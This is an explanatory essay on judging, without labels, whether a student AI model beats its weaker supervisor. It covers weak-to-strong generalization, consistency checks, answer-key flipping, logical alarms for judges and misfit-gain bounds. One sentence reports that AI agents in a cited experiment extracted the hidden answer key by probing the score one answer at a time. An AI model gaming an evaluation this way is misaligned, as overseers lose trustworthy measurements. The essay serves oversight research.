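# Refuting and certifying a student model's superiority over its supervisor without labels

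## What it takes to say that a student is better than its supervisor

People who train an AI model usually judge its answers themselves or have a second model judge them. This works as long as the judge knows at least as much as the model. When the model is more capable than the judge, some of the judge's corrections will be wrong, and people can no longer tell from a disagreement which of them is wrong. The *student* is the model whose answers people want to trust, and the *supervisor* is the person or weaker model that trains or oversees it. A *label* is the correct answer to a question, known independently of both. A student is *superior* to its supervisor on a stated set of questions if it makes fewer errors on them, even if it gets some wrong that the supervisor gets right.

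When every question has a label, anyone can show that a student is better than its supervisor by counting errors. But people most want a better student for questions that nobody has labels for.

The standard experiment on this problem comes from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the human supervisor's place. They trained the small model on labels, had it answer fresh questions, and then trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those answers, mistakes included. The large model could simply have learned to reproduce the mistakes. It did so only in part. In virtually every pairing the student ended up more accurate than its supervisor, whether the task was language classification (22 datasets), chess puzzles or predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer. To measure by how much, the researchers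 also trained the large model on true labels, took its accuracy as a ceiling, and computed

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A value of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that training on the supervisor's weak answers worked as well as training on labels would have. With a GPT-2-level supervisor, a GPT-4 student typically recovered about half the gap on the language tasks. On the preference task, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

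Researchers have since raised these numbers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning earlier methods by hand on small models and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a chat preference dataset. Nine Claude agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days, but one of their best ideas gave no gain above noise when the team tried it at production scale. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a predictor that estimates when the weak supervisor is right. Students trained only on the answers this predictor rates as reliable perform nearly as well as students trained on labels, and sometimes better. Weak-to-strong generalization does occur, then, but we can't assume it will in a new case. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes a simple regression model in which, in one regime, the student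 improves on its teacher only if the number of teacher-labeled examples is within a bounded interval.

All of these results depend on labels, because nobody can compute any of the three accuracies in the formula above without an answer key. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that there will be no labels for tasks humans cannot evaluate, and that they allowed themselves labels for scientific purposes. In Wen's experiment, the scores carried so much information about the labels that some agents recovered the answer key by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose.

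### Why the labels are missing

Sometimes the task is beyond the supervisor's ability. Burns and colleagues give the example of a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check to see whether it is safe and does what the user wants. Chess is a cleaner example. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that people can see whether a chess engine wins its games but cannot tell whether its evaluation of a particular position is right.

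Sometimes the outcome hasn't happened yet, as with any forecast, or is never observed. If a judge jails a suspect because a model predicts another crime, nobody will find out whether the suspect would have committed it.

Checking can also take too many resources. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a set of benchmarks for AI systems that make discoveries, lists problems for which the final check is unavailable, delayed or only a rough proxy for the real objective. Evaluators then use something they can measure instead, and that measurement is itself a fallible supervisor.

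The remedy for missing labels depends on why they are missing. Labels for a forecast arrive with time. If labels are expensive, money can buy a few *trusted labels*, which are correct answers reserved for settling what the unlabeled data leave open. If the task is too hard for anyone available to check, waiting and spending may not help. A cleverer statistic can't simply replace the labels either. For calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that every estimator that ignores the labels is badly wrong in some possible case.

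### Three claims about a student's errors

Suppose that on a stated set of questions the student makes $s$ errors and the supervisor makes $t$. People who find fault with a student may have any of three claims in mind:

- The student is wrong at least once: $s \ge 1$.
- The student makes at least some particular number of errors: $s \ge k$.
- The student makes at least as many errors as the supervisor: $s \ge t$.

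Refuting superiority requires showing that $s \ge t$, but a single counterexample shows only that $s \ge 1$. The chess engine that Fluri and colleagues tested plays far better than any human and still gives contradictory evaluations of some positions. These contradictions refute the claim that the engine is always right, but not the claim that it is better than human players.

Wrong answers to different questions count as separate errors, but $k$ contradictions between answers may not prove $k$ errors. If a student contradicts itself on ten pairs of questions and the same question appears in every pair, one wrong answer could explain all ten contradictions. If no question appears in more than one pair, the student has made at least ten errors.

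We cannot use even a large $k$ to compare the two without some information about $t$. A student with thirty proven errors in a thousand answers is still superior if it made no others and the supervisor made a hundred. Refuting superiority requires a lower bound on the student's errors that is at least as high as an upper bound on the supervisor's. Certifying it requires an upper bound on the student's errors that is below a lower bound on the supervisor's, and a long series of tests that finds no errors does not by itself put any upper bound on $s$.

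### Counting on the disagreement set

There is a way to compare the two totals without knowing either of them. Let student and supervisor answer the same 100 yes/no questions, and let them differ on 20. Those 20 questions are the *disagreement set*. On each of the other 80 the two are both right or both wrong, so the errors made there, say $c$ of them, count equally against both. On each of the 20, exactly one party is right. If the student is right on $r$ of them, then

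$$s = c + (20 - r), \qquad t = c + r, \qquad t - s = 2r - 20.$$

The unknown $c$ cancels, so the student is superior exactly when it is right on more than 10 of the 20 disagreements. Labels for the other 80 questions would not affect the comparison.

When the supervisor examines the 20 disagreements, it may find a *verified mistake*, a student answer that it can show to be wrong. It may also find a *verified correction*, a student answer that it can check and show to be right where its own was wrong, which is possible when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Ten verified mistakes refute superiority, because the student can then at best tie, and eleven show that the student is worse. Five are not enough, because $r$ could still be anywhere from 0 to 15, and the student could have made anywhere from 20 more errors than the supervisor to 10 fewer. Eleven verified corrections certify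 superiority, however the other nine disagreements turn out.

An error therefore affects the comparison only if it falls on a question where the student and supervisor disagree. If forty mistakes were found among the 80 questions on which they agree, the comparison would not change, since the supervisor made the same forty. A certified student can also be terrible. If both are wrong on all 80 agreed questions, and the student is right on 11 of the remaining 20 and the supervisor on the other 9, the student is superior with 89 errors in 100 answers to the supervisor's 91.

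To be better than its supervisor, a student must also disagree with it on some questions. Burns and colleagues note that if the two agreed on every question, their accuracies would be equal. The student's lead in accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions on which they differ, so a student that differs from its supervisor on 20 questions out of 100 can lead by at most 20 percentage points. In the basic version of their experiment, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy, a sign that the student had picked up some of the supervisor's errors. If a supervisor is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 80, at least ten of the agreed answers must be wrong. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers lowered agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong, but the researchers needed labels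 to see this. Without labels, a student that has started to contradict its supervisor could be getting better or worse.

Much of this changes when a question has more than two possible answers. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) discusses models that grade pairs of chatbot replies and may prefer either reply or declare a tie. When two such graders disagree, at most one can be right, and both may be wrong. The 20 disagreements then fall into three groups: those on which the student is right, those on which the supervisor is right and those on which neither is. The student is superior if the first group is larger than the second.

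A verified mistake by the student no longer counts as a point for the supervisor. Even with 19 verified mistakes among 20 disagreements, the student could still be better, because the supervisor may have been wrong on the same 19 and the student right on the last. Refuting superiority requires evidence that the supervisor's own answers were right, for instance on ten of the 20. Certifying superiority gets no harder, since eleven verified corrections still leave the supervisor at most nine wins. Six corrections can be enough if both turn out to be wrong on nine other questions, because the supervisor can then win at most five. With free-form answers, someone must also decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

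### Consistency checks

A supervisor that cannot judge any single answer may still be able to judge whether several answers fit together. Fluri and colleagues make this precise. Take questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with true answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, which nobody needs to know. A *consistency check* consists of a relation $P$ between questions and a relation $Q$ between answers, both of which a human can verify, such that

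$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

A model $f$ is consistent with respect to the pair $(P, Q)$ if its answers $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$ satisfy $Q$ whenever the questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ satisfy $P$. A *violation* is a set of questions that satisfy $P$ but whose answers fail $Q$. At least one of those answers must be wrong, because $Q$ would hold if they were all true.

Suppose that before the 2026 football World Cup, a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning. A team has to survive the group stage to win, so the model should have given Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If the model gave 40% instead, we could tell before any match was played that at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, but not which.

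Passing the check proves much less than failing it. A forecaster that assigns 50% to every event passes it, and a model that gives the same answer to every question passes any check that requires equal answers to equivalent questions. A model that passes on the questions tested may also still be inconsistent on others. Fluri and colleagues observe that consistency is hard to prove for most properties, whereas one violation is enough to prove inconsistency.

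A violation does not prove the student inferior either, even if the supervisor passes the same check. Suppose we ask both of them whether bridge A is longer than bridge B, and then whether B is longer than A. The bridges differ in length, so one correct answer is yes and the other is no. If A is longer, a student that answers yes to both questions contradicts itself but makes only one error, while a supervisor that answers no and then yes is consistent but makes two.

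Software engineers developed this kind of test long before anyone applied it to language models. They call a way to tell whether a program's output is correct an *oracle*, and many programs lack a practical one. For such programs, *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed deriving new test cases from old ones. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Nobody can easily confirm its answer, but if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from $x$ to $y$ must equal the shortest distance from $y$ to $x$. A tester can also split the reported path at an intermediate point, have the program find the shortest distance for each part, and check that the two add up to the total. A program that breaks such a relation has a bug, but satisfying it counts only as a pass, in the wording of *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic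 Testing* (2024), because the program might be wrong by the same amount in both directions. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool that applies the method to systems trained by reinforcement learning, also treats the relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Fluri and colleagues present their checks as an instance of metamorphic testing, for questions whose answers lie beyond human knowledge.

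The general point about testing goes back to Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), which considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. The circuit has $2^{54}$ possible inputs, and trying them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show "the presence of bugs" but never "their absence". He proposed to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and build programs whose structure allows a convincing demonstration that they are correct. That remedy depends on someone writing the program with the demonstration in mind, and nobody writes a network trained on examples that way.

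Karl Popper had already described the underlying logic for scientific theories. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he argues that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. Individual observations can contradict a universal statement but never prove it, and a theory that passes a test is supported only for the time being. An old objection to Popper also applies to consistency checks. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, a failed prediction may be the fault of another assumption used to derive it. In a consistency check, that assumption is the rule leading from $P$ to $Q$. For example, one chess rule in Fluri's study requires an engine's evaluation to stay the same after it plays its own recommended move. Even a sound engine's evaluation should drift slightly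 as the game goes on and uncertainty shrinks, so the researchers did not count small discrepancies as failures.

Popper's asymmetry applies to universal claims such as "the student is never wrong", which a single counterexample defeats. It does not carry over unchanged to superiority, because "the student makes fewer errors than its supervisor on these 100 questions" compares two finite totals. If the questions are yes/no and the two models disagree on 20 of them, ten verified student mistakes refute the claim and eleven verified student corrections establish it, so either verdict needs almost the same amount of evidence. The asymmetry lies in the evidence a supervisor can collect. A consistency check can find a violation, but finding none never by itself shows that a particular student answer was right. *One-sided evidence* is evidence that can expose errors but whose absence does not prove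 correctness.

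## What agreement and disagreement can prove without an answer key

Suppose we have only the student's answers and the supervisor's, with no labels and no known logical connections between the questions. A short argument shows that no comparison of these answers can tell us which of the two is better.

### Flipping the answer key

Any possible answer key to a yes/no test can be changed by reversing the answers to the questions on which the student and supervisor disagree. Their answer sheets stay the same, and so do their marks on the questions where they agree. On each disagreement exactly one of them is right, so reversing the key moves the point from one to the other. If they disagree on 20 questions and the student is right on 14, the student is ahead by 8. Under the reversed key, it is right on 6 and behind by 8.

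Every key has a partner of this kind, so as many keys put the student ahead as put the supervisor ahead. A procedure that uses only the student's and supervisor's answers must give the same result under both keys of a pair, so if it names a winner, it is wrong under one of them. A longer test or a more sophisticated statistic doesn't help. One key may be far more plausible than the other, but judging this requires an assumption about how the student and supervisor make mistakes.

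We can try the flip on real data. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) had three commercial language models grade 281 answers to arithmetic problems as correct or incorrect. A fourth model, Google's PaLM 2, had produced the answers. GPT-4 Turbo graded 232 of them correctly and Mistral Large 69. They disagreed on 209 answers, and GPT-4 Turbo was right on 186 of them. If we flip the key on all 209, Mistral Large leads by 163, the margin it had trailed by. The recorded grades are the same under either key, so we can reject the flipped one only because arithmetic problems have labels.

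The flip reverses the difference between the two error counts but leaves their sum alone, and the answers do put a limit on the sum. Each disagreement costs one party an error, so if $s$ and $t$ are the errors of student and supervisor and $d$ is the number of disagreements,

$$s + t \ge d.$$

The two graders must have made at least 209 errors between them, and one must have made at least 105. Corrada-Emmanuel starts from the simplest case of this, arguing that two experts who disagree on a test cannot both be 100% correct, whereas complete agreement rules out no evaluation. The claim about agreement is slightly too strong, because identical answer sheets must earn identical scores, though that shared score can be anything from zero to full marks.

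When there are more than two possible answers, we swap answers in the key instead of flipping them. Where the student and supervisor disagree and the key matches the student's answer, we change the key to the supervisor's answer, and vice versa. If both are wrong, we leave the key unchanged. As before, the more accurate model becomes the less accurate one.

The questions on which the student and supervisor agree don't affect a comparison of their error counts, but they can affect a comparison of their F1 scores. F1 combines the share of a model's yes answers that were right with the share of the true yeses that it found, and gives no credit for a correct no. Suppose four of ten true answers are yes. The student says yes six times, and the supervisor says yes to three of those six. Labels for the three disagreements show one yes and two noes, so the supervisor has one error fewer. The other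 three true yeses are among the seven agreed questions. If both models said yes to all three, the supervisor has the better F1, 0.86 against 0.80. If both said no to all three, the student has the better F1, 0.20 against 0. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) reduces the missing information to two counts on the agreed questions and derives exact bounds on F1 from them, so that an evaluator can tell when more labels are necessary.

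*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves a related limit on estimating a single model's inaccuracy. An evaluator needs a minimum number of labeled questions no matter how many unlabeled ones it uses, and this minimum grows with the variety of answer patterns that the rules under consideration can produce.

### Questions linked by logic

The flip relies on every answer key being possible. If we know how the questions are connected, we can rule some keys out. The simplest connection is that exactly one of two correct answers is yes, as with the two bridge questions or any statement and its negation.

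| Answers to the statement and its negation | Errors if the statement is true | Errors if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| yes, no | 0 | 2 |
| no, yes | 2 | 0 |
| yes, yes | 1 | 1 |
| no, no | 1 | 1 |

A violation therefore proves one correct answer as well as one error.

Suppose both parties answer 50 such pairs, or 100 questions, and the student contradicts itself on 5 pairs while the supervisor never does. The student must have made between 5 and 95 errors, and the supervisor may have made any even number from 0 to 100. Suppose also that the two give opposite answers on 25 of the student's 45 consistent pairs and agree on the other 20. If the student is right on all 45, and the supervisor is right on the 5 pairs where the student contradicts itself, the student makes 5 errors and the supervisor makes 50. If instead the supervisor is right on all 50 pairs, it makes no errors and the student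 makes 55. The same answers are therefore compatible with either party having made far more errors, even though only the student failed the consistency check.

More violations would not show which party is more accurate. If we reverse the entire answer key, each negation pair still has one yes and one no, so the new key is as legitimate as the old one. But every right answer becomes wrong and every wrong answer right, so whichever party was ahead is now behind. Negation pairs can therefore prove only a tie, for instance when both parties contradict themselves on all 50 pairs and so make 50 errors each.

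Other connections between questions can determine which model is more accurate. Suppose four people apply for a job that exactly one of them will get, and we ask both models whether each applicant will get it. Reversing the key would give the job to three people, so the reversed key is impossible. A supervisor that answers yes four times makes three errors whoever gets the job. A student that says yes to one applicant and no to the rest makes either none or two. The student is therefore superior under every possible key, which certifies its superiority without any labels. If the student and supervisor swapped answers, the same reasoning would refute the student's superiority.

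In general, we can count both parties' errors under every key that the connections allow. The answers certify the student if it makes fewer errors than the supervisor under every allowed key, and refute its superiority if it does so under none. If the student's answers contain no contradiction, they are an allowed key, under which the student makes no errors and the supervisor makes one for every disagreement. Consistency checks therefore can't refute the superiority of a student that passes all of them, unless it agrees with its supervisor on every question. By the same reasoning, they can't certify a student over a supervisor that passes all of them. They can decide the ranking only against a party that contradicts itself, and the negation pairs show that they often can't do so even then.

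The checks for contradictions in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) are already complete. They cover everything a standard of rationality implies for the answers at hand, so a more thorough search would find nothing more. For probabilities, the paper uses a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's, which says that a set of stated probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if nobody could combine bets at those odds to win money from the forecaster whatever happens. A computer can find the most profitable combination by linear programming, which maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow 60% and no rain 60%. Someone could sell it a bet on each outcome that pays 0.5 if it wins, collect 0.3 for each bet, pay out 0.5 and keep 0.1 whether or not it rains.

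If a model passes this test, the same answers can't be used to show that it is incoherent. But passing doesn't show that the answers are accurate, since a forecaster passes whether it gives rain a 90% chance and no rain 10%, or the reverse. Andrews warns that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

### Which evaluations remain possible

Corrada-Emmanuel has worked out systematically what a set of bare answers excludes. Take a test of ten questions, each with the correct answer "a" or "b". Three numbers describe how a model did: $q$, the number of questions whose correct answer is "a"; $x$, how many of those it got right; and $y$, how many of the "b" questions it got right. He calls such a triple an evaluation. Before we see any answers, $x$ can be anything from 0 to $q$ and $y$ anything from 0 to $10-q$, so the number of possible evaluations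 is

$$\sum_{q=0}^{10} (q+1)(11-q) = 286.$$

Then we learn that the model answered "a" four times and "b" six times. It cannot have been right about "a" more often than it said "a", so $x \le 4$, and likewise $y \le 6$. This leaves 210 evaluations.

The next step uses an equation. Each of the four "a" answers was either right, and counts toward $x$, or was a mistake on a "b" question, of which there are $10 - q - y$. Hence

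$$4 = x + (10 - q - y).$$

Corrada-Emmanuel calls this an axiom because every test-taker must obey it, whatever the subject and however they chose their answers. It excludes, for example, the evaluation $q=7$, $x=3$, $y=1$. If only one of the six "b" answers was right, the other five were given to "a" questions. There are seven "a" questions, so the model can have answered only two of them correctly, not three.

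Just 35 evaluations satisfy the equation. We can count them directly: anywhere from 0 to 4 of the "a" answers may be right, and anywhere from 0 to 6 of the "b" answers, which makes $5 \times 7$ combinations. (The paper prints 285 and 235 in one place and 286 and 210 in another. The second pair is correct.)

Logic has ruled out nearly nine tenths of the possibilities, but the model could still have any total score. It could have all ten right, if the key has four "a"s in the right places, or all ten wrong, if the key has six. The equation limits the score only if we assume something about the key. If seven of the correct answers were "a", for example, a model that said "a" four times could have at most seven right. We don't know $q$, so this doesn't limit a single model's score. But two models that take the same test share a key, and a value of $q$ that allows one a high score may rule out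 a high score for the other.

### An alarm that needs no labels

Corrada-Emmanuel builds on this with an alarm that requires every judge to be accurate enough on each kind of question, say more than 50% on both the "a" and the "b" questions. Since the equations involve only totals, the program doesn't need to try every answer key, only each possible number of "a"s and "b"s. For each, it checks whether all the judges could have met the requirement, given how often they gave each answer. If they couldn't have under any of these totals, at least one judge has failed the requirement.

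*Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers*, a tutorial for Corrada-Emmanuel's NTQR software package, gives an example in which two judges take a ten-question test. To pass, a judge must be right on more than half of the questions whose correct answer is "a" and more than half of those whose correct answer is "b". One judge answers "a" twice and "b" eight times, and the other does the reverse. The first judge can pass only if the test has at most three "a" questions, and the second only if it has at most three "b" questions. Both can't be true of a ten-question test, so the alarm goes off. If the second judge instead answers "a" three times and "b" seven times, both judges could pass with a key of two "a"s and eight "b"s, so there is no alarm.

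There is a shortcut for two judges. Suppose both are right on more than a share $p$ of the questions of each kind. Then $p$ times the number of "a" questions must be less than the smaller of their two "a" counts, and the same goes for every other answer. Adding these up,

$$p < \frac{\text{sum of the smaller counts}}{\text{number of questions}}.$$

For the two judges who gave opposite totals, the right-hand side is $(2+2)/10$, so they cannot both exceed 40% on both kinds of question.

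The arithmetic graders are a more serious case. Mistral Large called 27 of the 281 answers incorrect and 254 correct, while GPT-4 Turbo called 234 incorrect and 47 correct. Mistral Large could therefore have recognized at most 27 incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo at most 47 correct ones, so no answer key lets both graders exceed about 26% on both kinds of answer, let alone 50%. The labels confirm that both graders failed the 50% requirement. Mistral Large recognized only 26 of the 237 incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo failed narrowly by recognizing 21 of the 44 correct ones. Without labels, though, nobody could have known from these counts that GPT-4 Turbo had graded more than three times as many answers correctly as Mistral Large.

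Corrada-Emmanuel's demonstration with three possible answers is less convincing. It uses 25 comparisons of chatbot replies from the MT-Bench benchmark, with GPT-4 as one judge and a panel of the benchmark's own authors as the other.

| Judge | Prefers A | Prefers B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

There are 351 ways to divide 25 correct answers among the three options. Corrada-Emmanuel checked all of them and reports that the alarm goes off for any required accuracy above about 45 or 46%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), an earlier paper on the same comparisons, also reports that it goes off at 50%.

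The counts do not support this. If the correct answers were A six times, B fifteen times and a tie four times, the panel could have been right on 5 of the 6, 10 of the 15 and all 4, and GPT-4 on 4 of the 6, all 15 and 3 of the 4. Both would be well above 50% on every kind of comparison, so under its own rule the alarm should not go off. It should go off only if we require more than two-thirds. Matching the judges' answers comparison by comparison does not justify the 50% threshold either, because the joint counts in the earlier paper are also consistent with this answer key.

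Both judges did fall short of 50%, at least if we take a weighted vote of human experts as the answer key. The panel matched the experts on only 25% of the comparisons where the experts preferred A, and GPT-4 matched them on only 14% of the ties. (The September paper swaps the captions of the two tables with these results. This report follows that paper's text, which agrees with the October paper.) A correctly computed alarm set at 50% would therefore have missed two failing judges, so the example mainly illustrates how little we can conclude when the method raises no alarm.

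Comparing totals also discards information. Two judges might each answer "a" five times and "b" five times but disagree on all ten questions. Their totals are identical, so the alarm described so far cannot detect their disagreement. Yet exactly one judge is right on each question, so they cannot each be right on more than half of the questions whose correct answer is "a". Corrada-Emmanuel gives further equations for joint counts of the judges' answers, which make a stronger alarm possible, though it would still treat the two judges alike.

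### What sets off the alarm, and what doesn't

If the alarm is computed correctly and the test has a valid answer key, the alarm never goes off falsely. It is safe to assume that an arithmetic test has a valid key, but a test of preferences between chatbot replies may not, since the human experts in MT-Bench agreed with one another only about 80% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that the test may be at fault, and suggests that anyone who publishes an answer key based on the votes of several experts could also report the highest accuracy that all of those experts could have reached, given how they disagreed. An evaluator can also enter a proposed key as one more test taker. If the alarm goes off only after the key is added, either the key or one of the judges is at fault, and the evaluator can't tell which by logic alone.

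The same problem arises between the judges. Of the two who gave opposite totals, the first could be perfect and the second a failure if the key has two "a"s, and the reverse could be true if it has eight. To show that the student is wrong, we need independent information about the supervisor. If we know the supervisor made at most 10 errors in 100 answers and the student disagrees with it on 30, the student must have made at least 20 errors.

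Shared mistakes do not set off the alarm. According to the NTQR documentation, two classifiers that are wrong in the same way will pass, and Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues stress that the alarm can never prove that all the judges are working correctly. They recommend using enough judges that a few are more likely to fail than all of them at once. This weakness is particularly serious when one judge has trained the other, because errors that a student copies from its supervisor produce no disagreement.

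More judges help a great deal if their errors are independent, but even then they cannot rule out the flipped evaluation. Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) proves in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* that with three or more such judges on a yes/no test, only two mirror-image evaluations remain possible. A judge that is right on 80% of the "a" questions in one is right on 20% of them in the other, and someone still has to choose between the two evaluations.

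## Assumptions that turn unlabeled answers into a ranking

Reversing the answer key on the questions where a student and its supervisor disagree makes the better model the worse one. Ranking them without labels therefore requires an assumption that rules out the reversed key. One such assumption is that the student could have expressed the right answers. Another is that a third party treats both models alike, or makes its mistakes independently of theirs.

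### When disagreement measures improvement

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) studies questions with numerical answers, such as how soluble a molecule is. A model is better if its average squared error is smaller. The student already has a representation, which turns each question into a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the weights it uses to add these numbers up. The student's *class* is every function it can express by changing these weights.

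Let $f$ be the correct answer to a question, $g$ the supervisor's answer and $h$ the student's. Let $\langle a, b\rangle$ be the average of the product $ab$ over all questions, and let $\|a\|^2 = \langle a, a\rangle$. Training picks the $h$ in the class that minimizes the *misfit* $\|g-h\|^2$. This $h$ is the projection of $g$ onto the class, which is the point in the class closest to $g$.

The supervisor's error is $g - f = (g-h) + (h-f)$, and squaring gives

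$$\|g-f\|^2 = \|g-h\|^2 + \|h-f\|^2 + 2\langle g-h,\; h-f\rangle.$$

Now assume that the correct answers lie in the student's class. Then $h-f$ does too, because the class contains every weighted sum. The leftover $g-h$ must be uncorrelated with everything in the class, since otherwise the student could have moved closer to the supervisor by adding a little of whatever it correlated with. So the last term is zero, and

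$$\|g-f\|^2 - \|h-f\|^2 = \|g-h\|^2.$$

The left-hand side is the student's gain over its supervisor, which we can't observe without labels. The right-hand side is the misfit, which we can compute from the two models' answers alone. A student that satisfies the assumptions is never worse than its supervisor, and the more the two disagree, the better the student is.

Charikar and colleagues prove this for any convex class, which is one where a student that can express two sets of answers can also express any weighted average of them. The last term then cannot be negative, because if it were, a small step from $h$ toward $f$ would bring the student closer to $g$. The gain is therefore at least the misfit.

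Suppose the questions differ in three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each of which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and independently of the others. The average square of a sum such as $2u+z+v$ is the sum of the squared coefficients, $4+1+1=6$. The supervisor answers $2u+z+v$. The student's representation contains $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so its closest answer is $2u+z$, and the misfit is 1. If the correct answer is $u$, the supervisor's error is $\|u+z+v\|^2 = 3$ and the student's is $\|u+z\|^2 = 2$. The gain is 1, equal to the misfit and consistent with the identity. The student copied the supervisor's mistakes in $u$ and $z$ but not the one in $v$, which it couldn't represent.

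The numerical counterpart of flipping the answer key is replacing $f$ with $g+h-f$, which swaps the errors of student and supervisor. In the example, this turns $u$ into $3u+2z+v$. The assumption rules out this new key because it contains $v$ and therefore lies outside the student's class. The assumption concerns what the student can express and requires nothing of the supervisor.

Charikar and colleagues found that the gain roughly equaled the misfit on 100 synthetic tasks. They report that the misfit also accurately described the gain on three datasets of molecular properties, where small transformers supervised a larger one pretrained on a large collection of molecules. On one of these datasets, Lipop, the match was less exact. If the gain were at least the misfit, the student's error would be at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. For all eight supervisors, the student's average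 error was higher than that, for instance 1.07 instead of 0.90 with the best supervisor. Ranking the supervisors by this difference still identified the one whose student had the smallest error, but the ranking requires labels because it uses each supervisor's own error. With the misfit alone, we could estimate how much each student improved on its supervisor but not which student is best.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to classification in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. They measure error by cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that a model gave to the right answer. The student must again be able to express the truth, and it must be trained in a slightly unusual way. They point out that the result guarantees nothing about accuracy. A student can have a lower loss than its supervisor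 and still make more errors. Suppose that a supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 60% on nine yes/no questions and 0.1% on a tenth, while a student gives it 49% on all ten. The student has the lower loss, 0.71 against 1.15, but it gets every question wrong, while the supervisor gets only one wrong.

### When the truth lies outside the class

If the student can't express the correct answers, it may drop a part of the supervisor's answer that was right. Li and Cai (2026) show this in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, using the supervisor and student from the example above. The first row of the table repeats the case in which the student can express the correct answers, and the other two rows are from Li and Cai.

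| Correct answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $\tfrac12 u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| $-\tfrac12 u - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

The misfit is 1 in every row because the supervisor always answers $2u+z+v$ and the student always answers $2u+z$. In the second row, the supervisor is exactly right about $v$, and the student drops that correct term. In the third row, the supervisor has the effect of $v$ backwards, so ignoring $v$ is a large improvement.

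For any student that is a projection onto a class of weighted sums, the general formula is

$$\text{gain} = \|g-h\|^2 - 2\langle f,\; g-h\rangle.$$

Unlabeled data determine the first term exactly. The second depends on how the correct answers correlate with the part of the supervisor's answers that the student left out. In the example, this part is $v$. If the correct answer contains $b$ times $v$, the gain is $1-2b$, so the student is better only when $b$ is below one half.

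As with the flipped answer key, a rule that uses only the answers can't distinguish Li and Cai's two worlds. Even if the rule is randomized, it outputs "the student is better" with the same probability $p$ in both. It is wrong with probability $p$ in the world where the student is worse and $1-p$ in the world where the student is better. One of these probabilities is at least one half, so every label-free rule does no better than a coin toss in at least one of the two worlds. This holds even with unlimited unlabeled questions and more students trained on the supervisor's answers.

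Knowing how good the student could have been doesn't help determine whether it beats the supervisor. In both worlds, the student trained on labels would answer with $\tfrac12u$ or $-\tfrac12u$ and have an error of 1, far below the supervisor's. The student has the better representation for this task, but after training on the supervisor's answers it may still be worse than the supervisor.

We can weaken this assumption, though. Suppose we know that a student trained on labels would have an error of at most $\rho^2$ because of what it can't express. Li and Cai's bounds then put the gain between $\|g-h\|^2 - 2\rho\|g-h\|$ and $\|g-h\|^2 + 2\rho\|g-h\|$. The lower end is positive when the misfit, $\|g-h\|^2$, is more than $4\rho^2$, which certifies the student's superiority without labels for the questions at hand. The upper end is always positive, so it can never refute superiority. Choosing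 $\rho$ still requires other evidence, such as labeled questions of a similar kind.

Real models do not satisfy the original assumption. Mulgund and Pabbaraju had GPT-2 supervise larger versions of itself on four language datasets, and AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervise two newer ones on two image datasets. Every language student ended up with a lower loss than its supervisor, and on both kinds of data a larger misfit went with a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. One reason was that even students trained on true labels still had a substantial loss, so the truth lay outside their class. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju replaced the true labels with the predictions of the best label-trained student, misfit and gain matched much more closely. This supports their explanation, but the comparison measures closeness to another model rather than to the truth.

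In these experiments the misfit overstated the size of the improvement but not its direction. Charikar and colleagues also produced cases where the direction was wrong. In one, they made the eight-layer network the supervisor and the two-layer network the student. The supervisor's answers were almost correct, so the student was usually wrong where it differed from them, and the misfit measured how much worse the student was. The same thing happened with the eight-layer network as the student when both networks had learned their representations from very little data, because the larger network had then learned the worse representation. Charikar and colleagues conclude that a model should be judged strong by its representation, not its size. Without labels, it's hard to know which of two models has the better representation for a new task.

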